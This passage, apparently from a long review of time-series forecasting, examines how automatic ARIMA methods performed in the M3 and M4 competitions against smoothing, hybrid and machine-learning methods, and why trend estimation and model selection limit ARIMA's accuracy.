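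The four methods from Theta to damped-trend smoothing are so close that their order means little. ARIMA and damped-trend smoothing have almost the same sMAPE, and ARIMA is ahead on the OWA only because of its lower MASE. Theta has the lowest sMAPE of the four but the highest MASE, so giving MASE enough extra weight would put ARIMA ahead of it.

Chance may also explain some of the differences between methods. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) scored the ten best M4 submissions on a sample of 1,000 monthly series and got OWAs up to 0.03 away from their published monthly values. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of series, so the equivalent for all 48,000 monthly series would be about 0.004. This is only a rough guide, because methods tend to do badly on the same series, so the gaps between their scores vary less than the scores themselves. Still, the difference of 0.004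 between ARIMA and damped-trend smoothing is weak evidence that either is more accurate, while the winner's lead of 0.08 over ARIMA is far too large to be due to chance.

Average ranks show similar results. Löning and Király ranked twelve methods on each series by sMAPE, using the original M4 forecasts. ARIMA's average rank was 5.47, close to Theta's 5.44 and Comb's 5.45, while damped-trend smoothing had 5.64 and Naïve 2 had 6.74. Holt's method averaged 5.78, much better than single smoothing's 6.70, even though its average sMAPE was worse. It was often reasonably accurate but made large errors when it extended a misleading slope.

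### Agreement with M3

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018), the first report on the results, lists replication of the earlier competitions as one purpose of M4. The M3 order largely held for the six standard methods that appear in both the M3 results and the table above. By sMAPE, the order in M3 was Theta, damped trend, ARIMA, single smoothing, Holt and Naïve 2. In M4 only Holt and Naïve 2 changed places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ranking the M4 results by OWA instead puts ARIMA ahead of damped trend and Holt ahead of single smoothing, and the correlation with the M3 order falls to 0.89.

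This is good evidence that M3's ranking of the standard methods was not due to the particular 3,003 series it used. The evidence is slightly weaker for ARIMA than for the other methods, because the ARIMA forecasts came from Forecast Pro in M3 and from auto.arima in M4.

### Results by frequency

The overall score conceals large differences between the six groups. These are the published OWAs, again recovered from Löning and Király's rerun, except for the winner's, which they quote directly:

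| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.851 | 1.046 | 0.440 |
| Theta | 0.872 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 1.006 |
| Comb | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.978 | 1.556 |
| **ARIMA** | **0.892** | **0.898** | **0.903** | **0.932** | **1.045** | **0.577** |
| Damped trend | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.924 | 0.917 | 0.997 | 1.141 |
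| Holt | 0.947 | 0.932 | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.995 | 2.748 |
| Single smoothing | 1.002 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

On yearly data ARIMA did worse than Comb and Theta, and slightly worse than damped-trend smoothing. On monthly data it had the lowest OWA of the standard methods, though only 0.003 below Theta's. ARIMA also did better on monthly series than on yearly ones in M3. On quarterly data its sMAPE in M4 was 10.4%, against 11.0% for Naïve 2, whereas in M3 B-J automatic had a higher average sMAPE than Naïve 2.

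ARIMA's worst result was on daily data, where its errors were 4.5% larger than those of Naïve 2 (a score of 1.045). Hardly any method did well on these series. The overall winner of M4 scored 1.046, and the best score in the table was Comb's 0.978. *Card forecasts for M4* (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2020), which describes one of the successful entries, explains that the daily data are mainly financial and so offer little for a model to exploit. Only 37% of the daily series are labelled "finance", but the scores suggest that many of the others behave similarly. The daily series are by far the longest in M4, so the result also shows that a long history is not enough to make ARIMA accurate.

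The hourly data gave the opposite result. ARIMA's OWA was 0.577, while Theta and single smoothing were about level with Naïve 2, and Holt's method had errors almost three times as large as Naïve 2's. Holt's method extends the latest slope for 48 hours, which produces large errors if the history ends during, say, a morning rise that the seasonal adjustment has not fully removed. Comb includes Holt's forecasts in its average, which worsened its hourly OWA to 1.556.

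Most of ARIMA's advantage on hourly data came from following the daily cycle properly. A forecast that repeats the last 24 hours scored 0.628. Its sMAPE was as good as ARIMA's (13.9% against 14.0%), and ARIMA beat it only on MASE (0.94 against 1.19). This simple rule is therefore a better benchmark for ARIMA on hourly data than Naïve 2, which is too easy to beat.

ARIMA's success on hourly data barely affects its overall score, since only 414 of the 100,000 series are hourly. Mallona shows that the competition's winner drops from first place to third when the six frequencies count equally. Equal weighting would help ARIMA a great deal. Its average OWA across the six frequencies is 0.87, compared with 0.95 for Theta, 0.96 for damped-trend smoothing and 1.02 for Comb. Without the hourly data, however, ARIMA and Theta tie at 0.93, behind both Comb and damped-trend smoothing. Either overall average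 can mislead, so the score for the relevant frequency is more useful to a forecaster.

### An autoregressive method that won on hourly data

The best hourly forecasts came from a close relative of ARIMA. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *The M4 competition*, list the method of Doornik and colleagues, called Card, as first on hourly data, ahead of the overall winner. Its makers started from the observation that simple ARIMA models are hard to beat but occasionally produce wild forecasts. They fitted an equation to each series that predicts the logarithm of a value from the logarithm of the one before:

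$$\log y_t = \mu + \rho \log y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Most estimates of $\rho$ were close to 1, as in a random walk. In many short yearly series the estimate was above 1, which makes each forecast change larger than the last, so the forecasts explode. A single explosive forecast can greatly increase a method's average error, even over thousands of series. Card uses several steps to prevent this, nearly always working with logarithms.

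1. The first forecast, Delta, projects an average growth rate. It leaves out the largest past changes, compares the long-run average with recent growth, and uses whichever is smaller in size. If the two have opposite signs, it projects no growth.
2. The second forecast, Rho, uses the equation above with seasonal terms added. If the estimate of $\rho$ is close to 1, the program sets it to exactly 1, which amounts to differencing the series. It then shrinks the growth rate $\mu$ to the end of its 90% confidence interval that is nearer to zero, or to zero if the interval includes it. With estimated growth of 2% a year and an interval from 0.5% to 3.5%, Rho would project 0.5%.
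3. The program averages the two forecasts.
4. It attaches the averaged forecasts to the end of the series as if they were real observations, fits a richer autoregressive model to the whole, and takes that model's fitted values as the final forecasts. Doornik and colleagues call this calibration.

Even an explosive coefficient does no harm, because the last step produces fitted values and does not project the model forward. Calibration did not improve the forecasts for yearly data but greatly improved those for weekly and hourly data. For most hourly series, the calibrating model uses the values 6, 24, 25 and 168 hours earlier and an effect for each hour of the day. The value 168 hours earlier is from the same hour a week before, so the model can distinguish weekdays from weekends. A standard seasonal ARIMA model for hourly data has one seasonal period of 24 hours and cannot do this directly.

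Card has no terms in past errors and does not search over orders. It keeps ARIMA's autoregression and differencing, adds strong restraints on growth, and handles the seasonal pattern more carefully. Its success suggests that ARIMA's basic components suit hourly data well, and that an automatic program can use them and still forecast considerably less accurately than they allow.

### How much depends on the software

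Löning and Király's rerun replaced the R program with a Python one that also selects an ARIMA model automatically. ARIMA's quarterly sMAPE rose by 4.6%, while its weekly MASE fell by 11%. Under M4's formula, the change of software raised ARIMA's overall OWA from 0.903 to 0.916, which is more than the published gap of 0.006 between ARIMA and Theta. Theta improved slightly in the rerun, and its lead over ARIMA widened to 0.028.

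The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a collection of benchmark results, gives another set of ARIMA scores on M4 data. On yearly series, its ARIMA has an sMAPE of 16.0%, nearly a point higher than in the competition and worse than the 15.4% for ETS in the same archive. ETS is also ahead by 0.2 points on quarterly series, but ARIMA is ahead by 0.1 points on daily series.

The hourly result is the most sensitive to the choice of ARIMA variant. For those series, the Monash archive used a variant that models the seasonal pattern with sine and cosine waves and applies ARIMA to what remains. Its average sMAPE was 36.0%, more than twice the 14.0% that auto.arima achieved in the competition. The median was also high, at 32.2%, so a few very large errors do not explain the average. The seasonal ARIMA models that auto.arima selected therefore do well on hourly data, but not every method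 that uses ARIMA does.

On daily data, too, the settings can matter more than the family of models. Nixtla, a company that makes forecasting software, compared its own automatic ARIMA with the R program and reported a MASE of 3.26 for its own and 4.46 for R's. The R program had scored 3.41 in the competition, so Nixtla must have run or scored it differently. Naïve 2 scored 3.28, about the same as the best of these three ARIMA results.

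### The winning hybrid and the pure machine-learning entries

Slawek Smyl, then a forecaster at Uber, won M4 with a method that combines exponential smoothing with a neural network. The smoothing equations estimate the level and seasonal pattern of each series. The program removes these from the data, uses the network to predict how the adjusted series will move, and then restores them to obtain the forecast. Some parameters are specific to each series, while the network learns its parameters from many series together.

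Smyl's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's and 10% lower than ARIMA's. Makridakis and Petropoulos give the method's improvement over Naïve 2 as 19.3%, which is the difference divided by Smyl's error. Dividing by Naïve 2's error, as is more usual, gives 16%. The advantage over ARIMA was large on yearly, monthly and hourly data and absent on daily data.

The neural network was only part of the reason for this success. Smyl's method could also learn from thousands of series how yearly data tend to develop, while ARIMA and the smoothing methods estimate everything from one series, and a typical yearly series has only 29 values. Löning and Király call the comparison unfair because M4 ranked the two kinds of method together without distinguishing them. Their objection matters for judging ARIMA as a model, but it matters less to a company with thousands of products, which can train a method on all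 of them. Someone with a single series does not have that option unless a suitable model already exists.

The pure machine-learning entries did badly. Makridakis and colleagues report that none of the six was more accurate than Comb and only one beat Naïve 2. According to Löning and Király, the best of the six, a convolutional neural network, beat ARIMA on yearly data, with an OWA of 0.859, but was worse than ARIMA on the other five frequencies.

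The organisers' two small neural networks had sMAPEs of about 21% and 22%, compared with 13.6% for Naïve 2. Outdated software caused some of the error. With newer versions of the same tools, Löning and Király reduced the sMAPEs to 15.1% and 16.5%, still worse than Naïve 2. They trained each network on one series at a time, so they did not test the learning across series that helped Smyl.

Twelve of the seventeen most accurate methods averaged forecasts from several approaches, most of them statistical. These combinations included the runner-up, FFORMA, and some used ARIMA as a component.

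### Prediction intervals

M4 was the first M competition to score prediction intervals. Twenty submissions included valid ones, and the organisers added intervals for one benchmark and for the ARIMA and ETS standards. They used the mean scaled interval score, or MSIS, which rewards narrow intervals but penalises every outcome that falls outside. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ and an actual value $y$, the contribution of one forecast is

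$$\frac{1}{s}\left[(U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-U,\,0)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the denominator of the MASE, and $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that may fall outside the interval. For 95% intervals $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit. Suppose $s$ is 4 and the interval runs from 90 to 130. If the outcome is 120, the score is 40 / 4, or 10. If the outcome is 132, the penalty adds 80 and the score is (40 + 80) / 4, or 30. Very wide intervals avoid penalties but raise the score on every forecast, and the expected score is lowest when the forecaster gives the true limits.

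The two most accurate methods, Smyl's hybrid and the runner-up FFORMA, also did very well at specifying 95% prediction intervals. Makridakis and colleagues call this success amazing, and Makridakis and Petropoulos write that, as far as they know, no method had estimated uncertainty so precisely before.

Card came third on intervals. Doornik and colleagues, who built it, report that on yearly data the standard formulas gave intervals that were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead, because the formulas let uncertainty grow too slowly with the horizon. They changed the rate of growth and then chose the overall width that scored best on data they had held back. They submitted 90% intervals although the target was 95%, because the narrower ones had scored marginally better in their yearly tests. After the deadline they discovered that the narrower intervals did not score better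 at the other frequencies.

### Computing time

The organisers measured how long the methods took to forecast all 100,000 series. Löning and Király reproduce the times for the standard methods, and SAS, a statistical software company, reports the times for the two leading entries.

| Method | Time for all series |
|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 12 seconds |
| Single smoothing | 8 minutes |
| Theta | 13 minutes |
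| Damped trend | 15 minutes |
| Comb | 33 minutes |
| **ARIMA** | **51 hours** |
| Smyl's hybrid | 6 days |
| FFORMA | 32 days |

ARIMA needed about 1.8 seconds per series, roughly 240 times as long as Theta. The difference is negligible for a few series but serious for a retailer who updates a million forecasts every night. Running time also depends on the software. Löning and Király's Python version of ARIMA took five times as long as the R program, probably because R can use a faster approximation to estimate the models. Card, which includes an autoregression but doesn't search over orders, forecasts all the series in under half a minute on its developers' desktop computer.

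In M4, ARIMA beat Naïve 2 by almost a full percentage point and also beat each of the three smoothing methods, whereas in the 1979 study Naïve 2 had been slightly more accurate than ARIMA. These results do not justify the conclusion Michael Gilliland of SAS drew from M4, which Makridakis and Petropoulos report with apparent approval, that it was time for the "death knell" for ARIMA models. The main argument against running ARIMA by itself is the computing time. On yearly, quarterly and monthly data, Theta or Comb took roughly one per cent of the time or less to produce forecasts of about the same accuracy.

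## Why ARIMA can lose to its own special cases

Damped-trend smoothing was more accurate than ARIMA in M3 and about as accurate in M4, even though every damped-trend model is also an ARIMA model. In principle, an ARIMA program could have picked the damped-trend model for each series and done just as well. A larger family of models can always fit the known history at least as well as any of its members, but a close fit to the past does not guarantee good forecasts. The program has to choose a model and estimate its coefficients from a short, noisy history, and it can go wrong in either step.

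### The smoothing methods written as ARIMA models

Single exponential smoothing is the easiest case. In an ARIMA(0,1,1) model without a constant, each change in the series is a new error plus a multiple of the previous error:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

To forecast the next value, set the unknown future error to zero, which leaves $y_n + \theta\varepsilon_n$. The last error, $\varepsilon_n$, is the difference between $y_n$ and the forecast of it made one period earlier, $\hat y_n$. Substituting this gives

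$$\hat y_{n+1} = y_n + \theta\,(y_n - \hat y_n) = (1+\theta)\,y_n - \theta\,\hat y_n$$

If $\alpha = 1 + \theta$, the right-hand side becomes $\alpha y_n + (1-\alpha)\hat y_n$, which is the single-smoothing formula. With $\theta = -0.7$, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.3. After the first period, the forecast change is zero, so the forecasts are flat, as in single smoothing.

Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, a review of research on these methods, gives the ARIMA equivalents of the others. In the notation of the smoothing equations above, they are:

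| Method | ARIMA model | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Single smoothing | (0,1,1) | $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$ |
| Holt | (0,2,2) | $\theta_1 = \alpha + \alpha\beta - 2,\ \ \theta_2 = 1 - \alpha$ |
| Damped trend | (1,1,2) | $\phi_1 = \phi,\ \ \theta_1 = \alpha + \phi\alpha\beta - 1 - \phi,\ \ \theta_2 = \phi(1-\alpha)$ |
| Theta | (0,1,1) with a constant | $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1,\ \ c = b/2$ |

The smoothing methods also restrict their coefficients more tightly. ARIMA software normally allows $\theta$ to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so $\alpha$ can be nearly 2, while single smoothing keeps it between 0 and 1. With $\theta = 0.5$, if a value was 10 above its forecast, the program would predict a further rise of 5. Some series behave like this, but in a short history a few coincidences can look like the same pattern.

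According to *ARIMA Models*, a set of university lecture notes, smoothing methods with multiplicative seasonality have no ARIMA counterpart. The smoothing entries in M3 and M4 divided the data by seasonal indices, so for seasonal series only the smoothing of the adjusted data is a special case of ARIMA. Methods with additive seasonality have ARIMA equivalents, but Gardner considers most of them so complex that an analyst using the Box–Jenkins method would be unlikely to identify them. These differences don't explain why ARIMA can lose to its own special cases on yearly data, which have no seasonal pattern.

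### What it costs to estimate a trend

A random walk with drift is the simplest model with a trend. Each value equals the one before it plus a constant drift, $\mu$, and a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

The natural estimate of the drift is the average past change, $\hat\mu$. A history of $n$ values contains $n-1$ changes, so the variance of this estimate is $\sigma^2/(n-1)$. The forecast for $h$ periods ahead is $y_n + h\hat\mu$. Any mistake in the drift is therefore multiplied by $h$, and its effect on the squared error is multiplied by $h^2$. The expected squared error is

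$$h\sigma^2 + \frac{h^2\sigma^2}{n-1}$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which no method can predict. The second is the cost of estimating the drift. A forecaster who leaves out the drift avoids this cost but misses the true trend by $h\mu$, so the expected squared error becomes

$$h\sigma^2 + h^2\mu^2$$

Estimating the drift improves accuracy on average only if $\mu^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2/(n-1)$, at any horizon. With 20 values, the drift has to exceed $\sigma/\sqrt{19}$, or about $0.23\sigma$, in either direction. If it is smaller, a no-change forecast is more accurate on average than the correct model with an estimated drift, even though the trend is real.

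A forecaster can also use part of the estimated drift. If the forecast uses a fraction $k$ of it, the trend adds

$$h^2\left[(1-k)^2\mu^2 + k^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}\right]$$

to the expected squared error, and the best fraction is

$$k = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2/(n-1)}$$

When the drift is exactly at the break-even point, the best fraction is one half, and it cuts the extra error to half of what either the full estimate or no drift would add. Suppose a firm's yearly sales grow by 2 units on average, with random shocks of about 10 units, and the firm has 20 years of data. For a forecast six years ahead, the expected squared errors are:

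| Drift used in the forecast | From future shocks | From the trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | 600 | 189 | 789 |
| None | 600 | 144 | 744 |
| Half the estimate | 600 | 83 | 683 |

With 20 values, using half the estimated drift beats both using the full estimate and assuming no drift whenever the true drift is between about $0.13\sigma$ and $0.40\sigma$. This helps because the forecaster doesn't know the true drift, and near the break-even point the data cannot reliably show whether there is any.

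Theta always makes this compromise, because it projects half the slope of the fitted line. Damped-trend smoothing does something similar at longer horizons. With $\phi = 0.8$, it adds 2.95 times the latest slope by the sixth period, while Holt's method adds six times the slope. A program such as auto.arima must either include the constant in full or drop it, so it cannot select Theta, even though Theta is technically an ARIMA model.

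Estimating the trend adds the most error when the series is short and the horizon is long. The added error is $h/(n-1)$ of the unavoidable error. That is 33% for a typical yearly series in M3, with 19 known values and a horizon of six years, but only 16% for a typical monthly series with 115 values, even at eighteen months. This helps explain why ARIMA did better on monthly than on yearly data in both competitions. A full ARIMA model has other coefficients to estimate too, but errors in those usually matter less at long horizons than an error in the trend.

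### Halving the trend in practice

Castle and colleagues turned this idea into a method called THIMA, for "trend-halved integrated moving average". It subtracts half the average past change from every change, fits a model with a single past-error term to what remains, and then adds half the average change back for each period forecast. This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with its constant fixed at half the usual estimate. A version called THIMA.log uses a simple rule to decide whether to take logarithms first. It takes them for about 97% of the yearly M4 series, and for those series it halves the growth rate.

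On the M3 data, THIMA.log had average sMAPEs of 16.1% on yearly series, 9.2% on quarterly and 13.8% on monthly. B-J automatic, which could search over ARIMA orders, had 17.7%, 10.3% and 14.8%. An ARIMA model with fixed orders and half the drift was therefore more accurate at all three frequencies than a program that chose the orders for each series. The comparison is somewhat biased toward THIMA.log, because its inventors designed it long after the M3 outcomes were public. The logarithms also account for some of its advantage. When Castle and colleagues added the same logarithm rule to Theta, its yearly error fell from 16.7% to 16.0%.

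They also built an artificial version of the yearly M4 data, in which the true process is known. The logarithm of each series, $x_t$, follows a random walk with drift:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \mu + \sigma(\varepsilon_t + \delta_t)$$

Each series gets its own drift, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 3% a year and a standard deviation of 3%. The size of the ordinary shocks, $\sigma$, also varies between series and averages 8%. The term $\delta_t$ is zero in 99% of years and in the other 1% adds a jump more than five times as large as $\sigma$, to imitate a crisis or a change in policy. With these settings, the simulated series closely match the real yearly series in the mean and spread of their growth rates and in how strongly each value depends on the last. The model omits a few extremely large breaks found in the real data.

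Castle and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of 28 values and forecast six years ahead. Cardt, the third method compared, is a later version of Card that includes THIMA.log in its average. All figures are sMAPEs in per cent.

| Average growth in the simulation | Theta | THIMA.log | Cardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 13.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 3% a year | 16.6 | 14.4 | 13.9 |
| 5% a year | 22.4 | 16.6 | 14.7 |

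With average growth of 1%, THIMA.log is as accurate as the more elaborate Cardt. With growth of 5%, halving the trend removes too much of it, and THIMA.log falls almost two points behind. This agrees with the formula, in which the best fraction of the trend to keep rises towards 1 as the drift grows relative to the noise.

The formula also suggests that estimation error only partly explains why halving the drift works on real data. For simulated series with average growth of 3%, the best single fraction of the drift is about 0.8, and half the drift would be slightly worse than the full estimate. But each simulated series keeps the same growth rate forever. If real growth rates tend to fade, the best fraction is lower. The M4 data give some support for this. On the real yearly series, THIMA.log was almost level with Cardt, with an sMAPE of 13.55% against 13.50%, while in the matching simulation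 it was half a percentage point behind.

*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) gives more direct evidence that trends fade. They fitted damped-trend smoothing to all 3,003 M3 series and recorded which coefficients gave the smallest squared errors in the known history. The best fit included some kind of trend or drift for about 99% of the series. It damped the trend in 84% of the series when the starting values came from the first five observations, and in 70% when they came from the whole history. Holt's method, which has a changing, undamped trend, was best for only 10% or 2% of the series, depending on the starting values. These percentages overstate the case a little, since any $\phi$ below 1 counts as damping, even 0.99.

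Gardner and McKenzie also found that damped-trend smoothing performs a kind of automatic model selection. At the limits of its three coefficients, it becomes another method, such as single smoothing, a random walk with drift or a straight line. They counted eleven possible methods, and the damped trend proper was chosen for only 43% or 28% of the series. Its advantage over a general ARIMA program is that all eleven methods produce fairly cautious forecasts, so a poor choice does limited damage.

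### What it costs to choose the wrong model

Estimation would be a smaller problem if the program always chose the right orders. Gardner's review describes a simulation in which Hyndman generated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process, for which single smoothing is the best possible method. A program then chose among ARIMA(0,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) models, each with or without a constant, using the AIC (the information criterion that AICc corrects for short series). The correct model was one of the six candidates, but the program often chose another, so its squared errors were significantly larger than those of single smoothing. The results were even worse when the random errors were not normally distributed. Real ARIMA programs consider many more than six models.

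Programs that choose among smoothing methods have the same problem. Gardner compared damped-trend smoothing, applied to every series, with a program that used the AIC to choose a smoothing model for each one. On the 1,001 series of the first M competition, the damped trend had an average percentage error of 16.2%, against 17.6% for the program. At 18 months ahead, the errors were 21.7% and 29.0%. In M3, the damped trend was also better on yearly and quarterly series, but the program was better by 0.1 points on monthly series. The AIC measures how well a model fits the history one step ahead, which may be why it chose models that made large errors at long horizons.

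Any program that picks a model for each series, whether or not it uses ARIMA, can pick the wrong one, and it needs enough data to make up for those mistakes.

### Changing one Box–Jenkins step at a time

Forecasters suspected early on that trends were the weak point. Reviewing the first M competition in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983), Gardner noted that methods with a linear trend tended to overshoot at longer horizons. The best long-range forecasts came from Rudolf Lewandowski's method, which usually weakened the trend progressively as the horizon lengthened. Armstrong and Lusk complained that competitions compare whole methods and so can't show which components help and which do harm. They proposed testing the components separately, and one of their hypotheses was that shrinking the trend improves long-range forecasts.

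Makridakis and Hibon ran such a test in 1997, using the 1,001 series of the first M competition. They started with an automatic Box–Jenkins program and changed one step at a time, measuring the percentage error at each horizon up to eighteen periods. In the table, ARMA means ARIMA without differencing. An AR(1) model uses one past value, an MA(1) model one past error, and an ARMA(1,1) model both.

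| Change to the procedure | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Deseasonalise first, instead of using a seasonal ARIMA model | Slightly better throughout, but not statistically significant |
| Take logarithms or powers | Very slightly better, with a larger gain at long horizons; significant only at horizon 18 |
| Remove a straight line instead of differencing | Slightly worse at short horizons, slightly better at long ones |
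| Use a damped or flat trend instead of differencing | Consistently better |
| Always use AR(1), AR(2) or ARMA(1,1) | At least as accurate as the program's own choice of orders |
| Always use MA(1) or MA(2) | Worse at short horizons, better at long ones |

Changing how the trend was handled made the most difference. Makridakis and Hibon tried four ways to restrain it. One took the trend from damped-trend smoothing, and another used the flat line from single smoothing. The other two started with either the fitted straight line or the latest change and shrank the trend at each step ahead, using a coefficient estimated from the data. All four were consistently more accurate than differencing. Three were also more accurate than an undamped straight line at every horizon, and the fourth was more accurate at all but a few.

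ARMA models that took their trend from one of the successful smoothing methods were slightly more accurate than those methods on their own, so the terms in past values and past errors do contain useful information. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that ARIMA's main fault was its reliance on differencing (the "I" in ARIMA) to handle trends.

The results for fixed orders are almost as damaging to the Box–Jenkins method. An AR(1) model used on every deseasonalised series, without autocorrelation plots or a residual check, did at least as well as the full method. Makridakis and Hibon inferred that neither step is necessary for accurate forecasts. They left it to later theoretical work to explain why pure MA models did worse at short horizons.

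This experiment has some weaknesses. Most of the differences were small, and apart from the choice of trend, few of the changes made a clear improvement. Makridakis and Hibon were also partly confirming a known result, because Gardner and McKenzie had already shown in 1985 that damped-trend smoothing did well on the same 1,001 series. M3 provides independent evidence, because damped-trend smoothing beat B-J automatic there on different series.

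### Whether the analysts were to blame

Defenders of ARIMA blamed its early defeats on unskilled analysts. But a program that applied the rules consistently should have beaten Andersen and Weiss, the two specialists in the first M competition, if they had made many avoidable mistakes.

Makridakis and Hibon's comparison used a 1991 version of Forecast Pro, which only matched Andersen and Weiss. Makridakis and Hibon also cite three studies from the 1980s in which automatic Box–Jenkins programs did about as well as Andersen and Weiss or better. In the 1983 commentary, Gardner saw no important advantage for the Box–Jenkins method anywhere in the competition, even though it took more expert time than any other entry.

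The comparison makes lack of skill an unlikely reason for ARIMA's poor results on those series. It also suggests that using only automatic programs in M3 and M4 probably did not put ARIMA at a great disadvantage. Some analysts might still do better, because the specialists and the programs followed much the same procedure and may have shared its faults. Both relied on differencing to remove trends, and skill at reading autocorrelation plots does not correct for that. An analyst who knew the business behind a series might know that its growth was about to slow, but the competitions gave no such information.

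### Learning the choice of orders from other series

If the choice of orders is part of the problem, a better way of choosing them should improve ARIMA's forecasts. Ordinary ARIMA programs start afresh with every series, without using results from the many thousands of others on which forecasters have already tried ARIMA models. *MetaARIMA* (Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares, 2026) uses the M4 data to learn which orders tend to forecast well for which kinds of series.

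Cerqueira and colleagues first tried a large set of ARIMA models on the 95,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly series of M4. For seasonal data there were 400 models, with $p$ and $q$ from 0 to 4 and all the other orders either 0 or 1. For yearly data there were 50. They fitted every model to the early part of each series, about 30 million fits in all, and measured its MASE on the held-back later values. They also described each series by 42 numbers, such as the strength of its trend and of its seasonal pattern.

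A machine-learning model then learned to predict, from those 42 numbers, which ARIMA models would be in the best quarter for a given series. Cerqueira and colleagues did not ask it to predict the single best one, because the top few models are usually so close that the winner is largely a matter of luck. For a new series, MetaARIMA works as follows:

1. It calculates the 42 numbers and gives each of the 400 (or 50) ARIMA models a score for how likely it is to forecast well.
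2. It draws up a shortlist of 25. The first is the model with the highest score. Each further choice balances a high score against similarity to the models already on the list, since two models that fail on the same series add little to each other.
3. It fits the 25 models to a short recent stretch of the series, four years long for monthly or quarterly data, and discards the half with the worst AICc.
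4. It doubles the length of the stretch and repeats the third step until one model is left. It fits that model to the whole history and uses it to forecast.

The forecasts themselves therefore still come from an ordinary ARIMA model fitted to one series.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested MetaARIMA on 5,141 series that they had not used in training, taken from the first M competition, M3 and a competition on tourism data. The table shows average MASEs. AutoARIMA, ETS and Theta are the automatic versions from Nixtla's Python package.

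| Data | MetaARIMA | AutoARIMA | ETS | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First M competition, monthly | **0.871** | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.923 |
| First M competition, quarterly | 1.703 | 1.688 | **1.661** | 1.667 |
| First M competition, yearly | 3.820 | 3.791 | 3.957 | **3.659** |
| M3, monthly | **0.714** | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| M3, quarterly | 1.140 | 1.233 | 1.144 | **1.119** |
| M3, yearly | 3.090 | 3.131 | 2.695 | **2.610** |
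| Tourism, monthly | **1.166** | 1.217 | 1.257 | 1.435 |
| Tourism, quarterly | **1.495** | 1.618 | 1.599 | 1.648 |
| Tourism, yearly | 3.477 | 3.635 | 3.630 | **3.448** |

MetaARIMA beat AutoARIMA on seven of the nine groups, and its errors were about 3.5% smaller on average. The largest gains, of nearly 8%, came on the M3 and tourism quarterly series. MetaARIMA was also the most accurate of the four methods on all three sets of monthly data. The usual way of choosing orders had therefore made ARIMA somewhat less accurate, enough in these tests to put it behind the smoothing methods on M3's monthly series.

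Better orders helped much less on yearly data. MetaARIMA closed about four fifths of the gap between AutoARIMA and Theta on M3's quarterly series, but less than a tenth on its yearly series. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that yearly series are too short to describe well, that 50 candidate models leave little room for improvement, and that smoothing may suit yearly data better. The earlier results on trends also suggest this last explanation, because MetaARIMA changes the choice of orders but does not shrink the estimated trend as Theta does, and the trend matters most in short yearly series.

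A wider search can make the forecasts worse. When Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of the shortlist on the monthly and quarterly data, accuracy improved up to about 20 or 30 models and then declined. With more candidates, a poor model is more likely to fit the history well by chance and be selected. Hyndman's simulation showed the same problem with only six candidates. MetaARIMA reduces it by removing most of the unpromising models before comparing the rest by AICc.

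Some of MetaARIMA's advantage may come simply from its limit on differencing. Its candidates use at most one ordinary difference, while AutoARIMA can difference a series twice, which makes the forecasts follow the recent slope indefinitely. A fairer test would give AutoARIMA the same restriction. MetaARIMA may also be improvable, since its shortlist can mix models with different amounts of differencing, which the AICc cannot properly compare.

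A fixed model can do well only if an earlier step has dealt with the seasonal pattern and the trend. Cerqueira and colleagues also tested several fixed models, and on M3's monthly series an AR(1) model had a MASE of 1.187, far worse than AutoARIMA's 0.737. This does not contradict the 1997 experiment, because Makridakis and Hibon had deseasonalised the series first, whereas this AR(1) model used the original data. On yearly data, which has no seasonal pattern to remove, the difference is much smaller, at 3.378 against 3.131.

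Among the 400 models, ARIMA(1,1,1)(1,0,0) had the best average rank on monthly series, yet even the best models were among the worst on some series. Choosing a model for each series can therefore improve forecasts, but one short history rarely contains enough information to choose well. The simulated M4 data gave a similar result for a much more flexible method. Smyl's hybrid had an sMAPE of 13.1% when Castle and colleagues trained it on all 10,000 series together, but 17.8% when they trained it on each series separately, the same as a no-change forecast.

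## Averaging ARIMA with other methods

A forecaster who cannot tell which method suits a series can average the forecasts of two or three. This avoids the risk of picking the worst method, and the average is often more accurate than any of the individual forecasts. Several of the best entries in M4 averaged ARIMA forecasts with those of other methods.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose $k$ methods forecast the same value. Each is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero in the long run. Each has error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average forecast is the sum of the $k$ errors divided by $k$. The variance of that sum contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, so the variance of the average's error is

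$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

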